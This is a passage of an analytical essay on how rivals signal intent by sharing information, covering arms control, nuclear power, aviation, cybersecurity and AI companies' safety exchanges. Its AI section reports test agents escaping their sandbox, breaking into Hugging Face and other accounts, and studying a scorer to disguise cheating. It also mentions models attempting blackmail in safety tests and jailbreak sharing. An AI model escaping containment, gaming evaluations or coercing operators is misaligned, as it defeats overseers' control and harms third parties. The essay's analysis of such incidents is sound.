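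A simpler calculation shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gets 4 a year by keeping the agreement and 13 a year by cheating, until the other side catches it and both return to an arms race worth 1 a year. The chance of catching a cheating state in any year is q. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 4/0.1 = 40, and cheating is worth (13 + 9q)/(0.1 + 0.9q). Cheating is therefore no better than keeping the agreement if q is at least 1/3.

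The monitoring state also gets 40 by keeping the agreement. Suppose it would get 30 + 15q by attacking, because monitoring that catches more cheating also exposes more weaknesses. It will keep the agreement as long as q is at most 2/3, so any q between 1/3 and 2/3 satisfies both sides. But if monitoring exposed four times as much, attacking would be worth 30 + 60q, and q could be no higher than 1/6. That is below the 1/3 minimum, so no inspection scheme would be both reassuring and safe.

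If satellites alone can catch one cheat in three each year, the states don't need inspections and the conflict doesn't arise. This explains why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, and building one took years, but a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", giving France reason to doubt British promises of protection. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in the first SALT talks, once satellites had improved.

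The INF Treaty needed inspections, and the first round of talks failed over them. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and factories. In the second round, negotiators settled for less access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both sides thought the checks were good enough.

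Iraq shows how badly a rival can misread a refusal to be inspected. It had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But Saddam had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons, so his refusals were weak evidence that he had them.

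Accepting inspections may not reveal a state's type either. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed no military secrets, two states could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempted they were to cheat or how little they trusted each other. An exploiter would also accept the agreement, and would comply for fear of being caught. As with the audit of capability figures, agreeing to inspections is evidence of intent only if an exploiter would lose something that a cooperative state would not, such as a secret weapon.

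Coe and Vaynman chose cases from very different periods and involving very different weapons, with arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They report that Soviet leaders eventually decided their generals had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. A state that refuses inspections on security grounds may therefore be mistaken, or covering up an embarrassment. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral monitor, much like the outside evaluators proposed for AI, but the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows that such a monitor can lose its neutrality.

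### New START's routine and its end

The longest-running recent exchange took place under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. The treaty's limits on each side's long-range nuclear forces took effect in February 2018. *START Counting*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the first figures the two countries declared, and a U.S. State Department summary gives the figures from a year later.

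| | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers, February 2011 | 882 | 521 | 700 |
| Warheads, February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,550 |
| Warheads, March 2012 | 1,737 | 1,492 | 1,550 |
| All launchers and bombers, February 2011 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 |
| All launchers and bombers, March 2012 | 1,040 | 881 | 800 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits when the treaty took effect, so it had to give up very little. Its later compliance with those two limits is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

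But the checking was thorough. Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. It also notified the other when weapons moved or changed status, and could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. By early 2021 the two sides had exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day, and conducted 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

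In up to ten inspections a year, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If Russia had put undeclared warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in a year, and 96% within three years. If it had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the yearly chance would have been about 10%. The inspections could therefore deter large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating.

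Each side learned a great deal about the other's missiles from this routine, but very little about its wider aims. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that the United States and Russia published their latest figures as usual on 1 March. Like the exploiter in the monthly game, Russia had reason to keep complying with New START whatever it planned elsewhere.

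The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms-control talks. He also said that Western specialists had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and called it absurd to ask for inspections of such bases.

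His complaint may have been a pretext, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. The inspection rules hadn't changed since 2011, but letting inspectors in had become more dangerous, at least in Russia's view, because the United States was now arming a country at war with Russia. When relations deteriorate, rivals need more reassurance, but the information that would provide it becomes more dangerous to share.

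The United States retaliated by withholding its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, but Russia did not return to the exchange. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that, even without the exchange, Russia did not go far beyond the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Satellite images could show missiles and bombers but not how many warheads were inside a missile. The State Department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt.

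New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without reviving the inspections. President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and said after the expiry that he wanted a better treaty. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then promised that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. According to *State Department Official*, the American official Christopher Yeaw said when asked that he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to do so.

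Lavrov's promise was close to cheap talk, because nobody outside Russia could fully check the warhead numbers. It might still have helped two willing sides coordinate, as written promises did in Charness's stag hunt. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned senators that if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do the same and get ahead.

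Little followed for months. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

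On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable or negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Five nuclear powers, including these three, had endorsed the same words in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

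The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports a possible change in China's position: Xi's statement left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, so China may not have dropped the demand. Declaring how many warheads it has, and letting someone count them, would be much harder for China to reverse than leaving a demand out of a statement.

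## How have other rivals shared safety knowledge and accident reports?

States disclose their weapons to rivals in arms-control declarations, and they have occasionally gone further by helping a rival prevent accidents with its own weapons. Companies in several dangerous industries routinely tell competitors about their mistakes. Some of this sharing reveals intent, but much of it continues because an institution penalizes those who withhold information or protects those who share it.

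### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, American engineers developed the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in June 1962. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech. The Soviet Union could learn from the speech what the locks did and why they were useful, but not how to build one.

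The United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed Americans. The speech also contained reassuring news for Soviet leaders about American weapons. They feared that West German officers might gain control of the American bombs in West Germany, and locks made that less likely.

The speech was weak evidence of American intentions. The United States gave up almost nothing by describing the idea, and even a government that hoped to win a nuclear war would not want one to start by accident. Such a government might also like its enemy's weapons to have locks, since these could delay retaliation. A trustworthy state and an exploiter would therefore both have found the idea of a lock worth sharing, as with the safety technique in the earlier cost table.

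Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, argues that the United States shared some nuclear safety technologies and withheld others partly because they differed in complexity. Soviet engineers could design a simple lock themselves once they knew the idea. But some safety devices, such as a switch that stays open until the weapon has undergone the acceleration of a real launch, have to fit the inner workings of a particular warhead. Sharing these requires experts from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks exposing its designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that such transfers need a high degree of trust. They are therefore less useful as a first step towards trust, even though the risk would make them more convincing than a speech.

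States had other reasons not to share safety technology. A rival with safer weapons might deploy them more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. American law restricts the release of weapon designs, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the nuclear powers may not help other states make nuclear weapons. The recipient may also distrust the technology. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but it did not share its permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would disable their weapons.

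Cooperation went much further in Russia in the 1990s. The United States paid for secure containers, safer railway cars and better protection for nuclear material, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together. This help was weak evidence of American goodwill, since the United States feared that thieves would steal the material. Russia arguably gave the better signal by letting Americans into places it had long kept secret, because those visits would have been riskier for a government preparing for a new confrontation. But Russia also badly needed the money, so even its openness was not clear evidence of cooperative intent.

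Chinese scientists sought American help in the 1990s with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but the Clinton administration refused. The two countries' laboratories began other exchanges, which ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Competition between them has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), which brought Chinese and American experts together at the centre in July 2026 to keep them talking. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues from the history of PALs that such contacts between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

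### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, but the warning never reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor had the same designer. They made the same mistake in March 1979, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

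American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. One company's accident had cost all of them public support and brought expensive new rules. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this situation. Utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories.

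The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, identifies which ones matter to other plants, and sends the lessons to every member. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work, and reports to the plant's management. INPO also grades the plant. An operator can therefore learn from a competitor's failure without waiting for that competitor to choose to share it.

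The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its evaluations and grades confidential, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see much of the material. An advocacy group sued for event reports that INPO had given the commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Confidentiality makes plant staff more willing to be frank, but the public has to trust the industry's own account of whether the system works.

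Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and staying out would be very expensive. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and takes INPO's grades into account. Chief executives also learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare, which embarrasses those at the bottom.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure wasn't enough by itself. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the owner changed little until 1987, when the commission found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because everyone knew the commission could step in.

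American reactors became more reliable over the same period. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also tightened its rules, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. No comparable group of American reactors stayed outside INPO, so nobody can separate its effect from those of regulation and financial incentives.

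The Soviet Union had a failure similar to the one at Davis-Besse. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 exposed weaknesses in the design later used at Chernobyl, but the authorities did not properly warn operators of similar plants. After Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Soviet and Western operators set aside Cold War secrecy and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Every operator of a commercial nuclear power plant is now a member. Like INPO, WANO circulates event reports, sends teams of peers to inspect plants, and gives their findings to the operator in confidence.

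WANO has less power over its members than INPO. It works across many countries without a single regulator or insurer behind it, and for two decades operators could choose whether to invite a review. Membership also did not ensure that operators disclosed serious risks. Tokyo Electric, a member, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but it did not give the Japanese regulator that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami wrecked the plant. WANO's members responded by agreeing to more frequent reviews, covering head offices as well as plants.

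### Aviation: protection for those who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out alerts. NASA has received more than two million reports since then, with around 100,000 in a typical recent year.

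The FAA also gives pilots an incentive to report. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days will usually escape a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Suppose a pilot who has made a mistake has a 20% chance of being caught and receiving a penalty of 10. Filing a report takes an hour, a burden of 0.5 on the same scale, and removes an expected loss of 2. Careful and careless pilots will both file, so a report is useful to other crews but is weak evidence of the pilot's character.

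Airlines also pool safety data. Since 2007 the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme has combined flight recordings with reports from crews. The more than 40 participating airlines operate about 99% of American airline flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't look up a named competitor's data. The programme's rules forbid using the data to punish anyone or to gain a commercial advantage.

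American airlines became extremely safe over these decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed. Voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people see a hazard and don't report it.

The best statistical evidence concerns how airlines learn from accidents and near misses in general. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each American airline with itself over time, from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This supports sharing accident reports with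 competitors, though the study doesn't isolate the effect of any reporting scheme. It also suggests that collecting reports of less obvious dangers achieves little unless someone recognises what they mean.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 of them the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These records existed before the collision, but nobody had acted on them in time.

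### Computer security: why contribute?

Companies that defend computers against the same attackers have a reason to share what they learn. Since 1998 the US government has encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, through which banks, for example, can warn each other about new attacks.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) explain in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* why such a centre may receive few contributions. Suppose a breach would cost each of two companies $16 million and has a probability of 1/(1 + z), where z is the company's own security spending in millions of dollars, plus half of the other company's spending if that company shares what it learns. A company keeps spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar, which happens at z = 3. The chance of a breach is then 25% and the expected loss is $4 million. The table shows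 each company's total expected cost, including security spending, in millions of dollars.

| | Other company shares | Other company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| This company shares | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| This company withholds | 5.5 | 7.0 |

If neither company shares, each spends 3. If both share, each gets the same protection by spending 2. If only one shares, it must spend 3, while the other receives half the benefit of that spending and needs to spend only 1.5 itself. Withholding is therefore better if the other company shares and no worse if it doesn't. Even a tiny cost of sharing would lead both companies to withhold, although both would prefer mutual sharing.

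In this example sharing saves money and leaves security unchanged. Gordon and colleagues show that security can rise or fall, because companies that share also spend less. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition for customers to their model and find instead that a company that shares more also has reason to invest more. Sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, partly because better security attracts customers to both and softens price competition. Close competitors should therefore be keener to share. In the earlier model of companies trading ideas, competition for the same customers broke the exchange down. The results differ because a security warning can make the whole market more attractive, while a new product idea mostly takes customers from the company that gave it away.

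Participation in the US government's own exchange looks more like free-riding. The Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends members technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, and lets them send back their own. The trade publication Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) found that the number of participants and the volume of data had grown, but that quality had improved little, partly because few participants shared anything.

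The programme later shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, as The Record reported from a later inspection. The fall in indicators is poor evidence about companies because it happened largely when one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that officials still had no final plan for the programme's future. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, was more positive about the wider effort and concluded that the 2015 cybersecurity law had helped threat sharing between the government and others.

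A private group can deal with free-riding more directly. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, mostly security companies that compete with each other, must contribute a minimum amount of threat data to keep receiving everyone else's. In the example above, a company that lost access by withholding would pay 7.0 instead of 5.5, so it would do better to share and pay 6.0. But a minimum amount doesn't ensure quality, and a member could still keep its most valuable finding for its own customers.

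Legal protection for sharing threat information has become unreliable. Besides its antitrust exemption, the 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share and exempts that information from public disclosure requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and for three days in early 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension expires on 11 December 2026.

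Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House's annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal of the law, but the Senate's doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only if it comes with new limits on how officials deal with social media companies. The recent extensions were part of temporary spending bills, and another such bill was the most likely outcome at the end of November, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

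The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that sharing hadn't changed much, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Companies that already have partners, procedures and a reason to share may continue for a while without a firm legal guarantee. This is some evidence that legal risk doesn't explain every failure to share, but the organisations Daniel described had built those habits while they were legally protected.

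### When intent matters and when it doesn't

The four fields differ in how much rivals need each other to be safe, and in what happens to those who stay silent.

| | Does one accident hurt all? | Do shared data help a competitor? | Who holds the data? | Who punishes silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, if it could start a war | Yes, if they expose weapon designs | Each government | Usually nobody |
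| Nuclear power | Yes, through public fear and new rules | Little, where utilities have separate territories | INPO and WANO | Other operators and, in the United States, the insurer and regulator |
| Aviation | Partly | Little, once names are removed | NASA and MITRE | The FAA, by protecting only those who report |
| Computer security | Often, if companies use the same software | Sometimes | Industry centres and government | Usually nobody, but some groups cut off members |

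Intent had almost no bearing on whether an operator joined INPO, much as it has little bearing on disclosure that the law requires. Suppose pressure from the insurer meant that 99% of careful operators and 97% of careless ones would join. Membership would then raise the estimated probability that an operator was careful only from 0.4 to 0.405. Refusal would be much stronger evidence, lowering that probability to about 0.18.

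The aviation schemes also make reporting depend less on cooperative intent, because honesty is the safer choice for the person who made the mistake. In computer security, a company that sends useful warnings when most others send none may be showing that it is willing to cooperate. It may also be advertising its skill, particularly if it sells security products.

Intent mattered most between nuclear-armed states, where nobody could force either side to share and useful help could expose secrets. Their clearest acts of cooperation took place in Russia in the 1990s, after the Cold War, when both governments already had other reasons to trust each other. The nuclear industry groups INPO and WANO and NASA's aviation reporting scheme needed much less trust to start, but each started only after a disaster that an earlier warning might have prevented.

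## What have competing AI companies shared, and how credible was it?

AI companies have shared safety information with each other mostly by choice, since no insurer or regulator has required it. Their sharing can therefore reveal more about intent than a nuclear operator's membership of INPO does. How much an act of sharing reveals depends on what the company gave up, whether rivals could check the act, and whether a company intent on exploiting them would have done the same.

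### A system card and a delayed release

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, an early attempt to judge such acts. The paper, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies to AI the four kinds of cost that Quek tested. For example, a public promise to test models ties a company's hands, building test facilities is a sunk cost, and monitoring how data centres use their chips creates installment costs. Research that makes models easier to interpret is expensive now, but a company may recover the money later.

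Imbrie and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing a model's dangers and what its developer has done about them. The card included harmful answers that early versions had given to testers. The researchers counted it as a costly signal, but thought OpenAI had overshadowed it by launching ChatGPT four months earlier, which pushed competitors to hurry. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, when similar products were already available. The researchers saw this delay as a signal of restraint, because Anthropic went without revenue and attention while it waited.

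Publishing the system card probably put OpenAI at little net disadvantage. OpenAI spent months on testing and disclosed flaws, but the card also reassured customers and regulators. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. A company that intended to exploit its rivals' cooperation could have published the same documents.

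Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since a company set on winning would have lost more by waiting. But rivals couldn't observe the delay at the time and learned of it mainly from Anthropic's own account. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up. If it expected to lose little by waiting, the delay is weak evidence of its intentions.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper could harm the company while the FTC was investigating OpenAI. His complaint shows that safety documents have audiences other than competitors, including regulators.

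### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Its members took until March 2025 to sign an agreement, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year settling its scope and legal protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

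- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the people trying to steal or manipulate a model and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for requests that could help either defenders or attackers. In June, the Forum's director told Congress that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were party to the agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers were not part of it, although the Forum planned to try sharing with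 other leading companies.

A member that receives a jailbreak can check it within minutes by trying it on its own model. An exploiter would share jailbreaks too, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so the sender gives up little and may get a useful warning in return.

Reports about capabilities could reveal more. A company that told its rivals an unreleased model had become very good at hacking would also be telling them how advanced its work was. But a member can stay in the agreement without ever sharing such a finding, and the agreement doesn't appear to require a minimum contribution, whereas the Cyber Threat Alliance does. The Forum's update gives no figures by company or by kind of information, so outsiders can't tell how often members exchange these findings.

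In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to exchange information on Chinese companies' attempts to distil their models, including methods of detection, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report. The three may have been unsure how much the law allowed them to share, since Meserole told Congress two months later that clearer guidance on distillation would be particularly useful. A company intending to exploit its rivals would also have joined in, because each company was protecting its own lead.

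Many developers also have private channels to the US government. Meserole asked Congress to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) had also argued for clearer protections in an issue brief that May.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published a common method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, 2026). It plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, a company will find it harder to exaggerate a rival's weakness or play down its own.

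### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override those instructions, but were worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude on most measures, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests.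 Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator when the test gave them a strong reason to.

This information was unusually credible because each company's competitor chose the questions and reported the answers. It was weaker evidence of cooperative intent, because the models were already on sale and either company could have run many of the tests without permission. Taking part also meant relaxing safeguards and risking bad publicity, but an exploiter might have accepted that in return for a close look at its rival's models. In Kydd's two-round game, both types would take a first step with so little at stake.

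Outside this exchange, the two companies didn't trust each other much. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies do not appear to have published a second such exchange by December 2026. Testing each other's unreleased models would have been a larger and more revealing step.

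### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

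| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also got into four accounts on other services |
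| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the incident at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and two outside groups publish a 91-page one |

OpenAI publicly disclosed what had happened a day after it found the evidence. It also notified the owners of the affected services, told a software maker about the flaw its agents had exploited, and briefed its board's safety committee. It hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the models had behaved. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their unedited reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent.

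OpenAI's first public account was incomplete. It credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally, but the later timeline puts the team's alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI also said at first that the agents had been looking for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work. This explanation is more worrying, and the public might not have learned of it without outside reviewers.

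The August report also disclosed an earlier warning. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Critics wanted OpenAI to share more. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that its report was less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the June warning fell outside their review. Even an honest review can leave out what matters most if the company chooses the period it covers.

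After the August conference talk, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had kept training the same model that had attacked its systems, instead of returning to an earlier version. In *Import AI 468* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stressed that he had no inside knowledge and urged OpenAI to disclose what it had done. As a competitor, Clark had an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but he also had the expertise to know which question to ask.

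Accepting responsibility hurt OpenAI, but it was weak evidence of good intentions because Hugging Face was already investigating and might have identified OpenAI anyway. If 95% of trustworthy companies and 90% of exploitative ones would have confessed at that point, a rival whose trust in OpenAI started at 0.4 should have raised it only to 0.41. It was less predictable that OpenAI would hand over the agents' unedited reasoning. If 60% of trustworthy companies and 20% of exploitative ones would have done that, it would raise the rival's trust from 0.4 to 0.67. These percentages are guesses, but sharing the reasoning was probably stronger evidence than confessing, since the records could have embarrassed OpenAI in ways it couldn't foresee.

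OpenAI also paused parts of its work on new models, Axios reported in September. Pausing during a race is a real sacrifice, and one an exploiter would be particularly reluctant to make. But rivals would have needed to know what OpenAI had stopped and for how long, and they had little besides its word. The company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted one and that other companies lacked one too. Without such a policy, rivals can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents has had none.

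### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

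By itself, a call for everyone to slow down is little evidence of cooperative intent. Trustworthy developers and exploiters both gain when their rivals slow down, so both would make the call and applaud others who made it.

The essay did provoke a political backlash. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called such predictions irresponsible. But a company planning to exploit its rivals would have faced the same backlash, and would have gained more than a cooperative one if those rivals had slowed down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, offered a commercial explanation, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

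Private conduct is slightly better evidence. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026) reports that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before the essay appeared. Lehane said OpenAI had been talking with the other two for several weeks, Claims Journal reported. Private talks bring no publicity and carry some antitrust risk, so these can't have been purely for show. But companies that wanted rules to suit themselves would have held them too.

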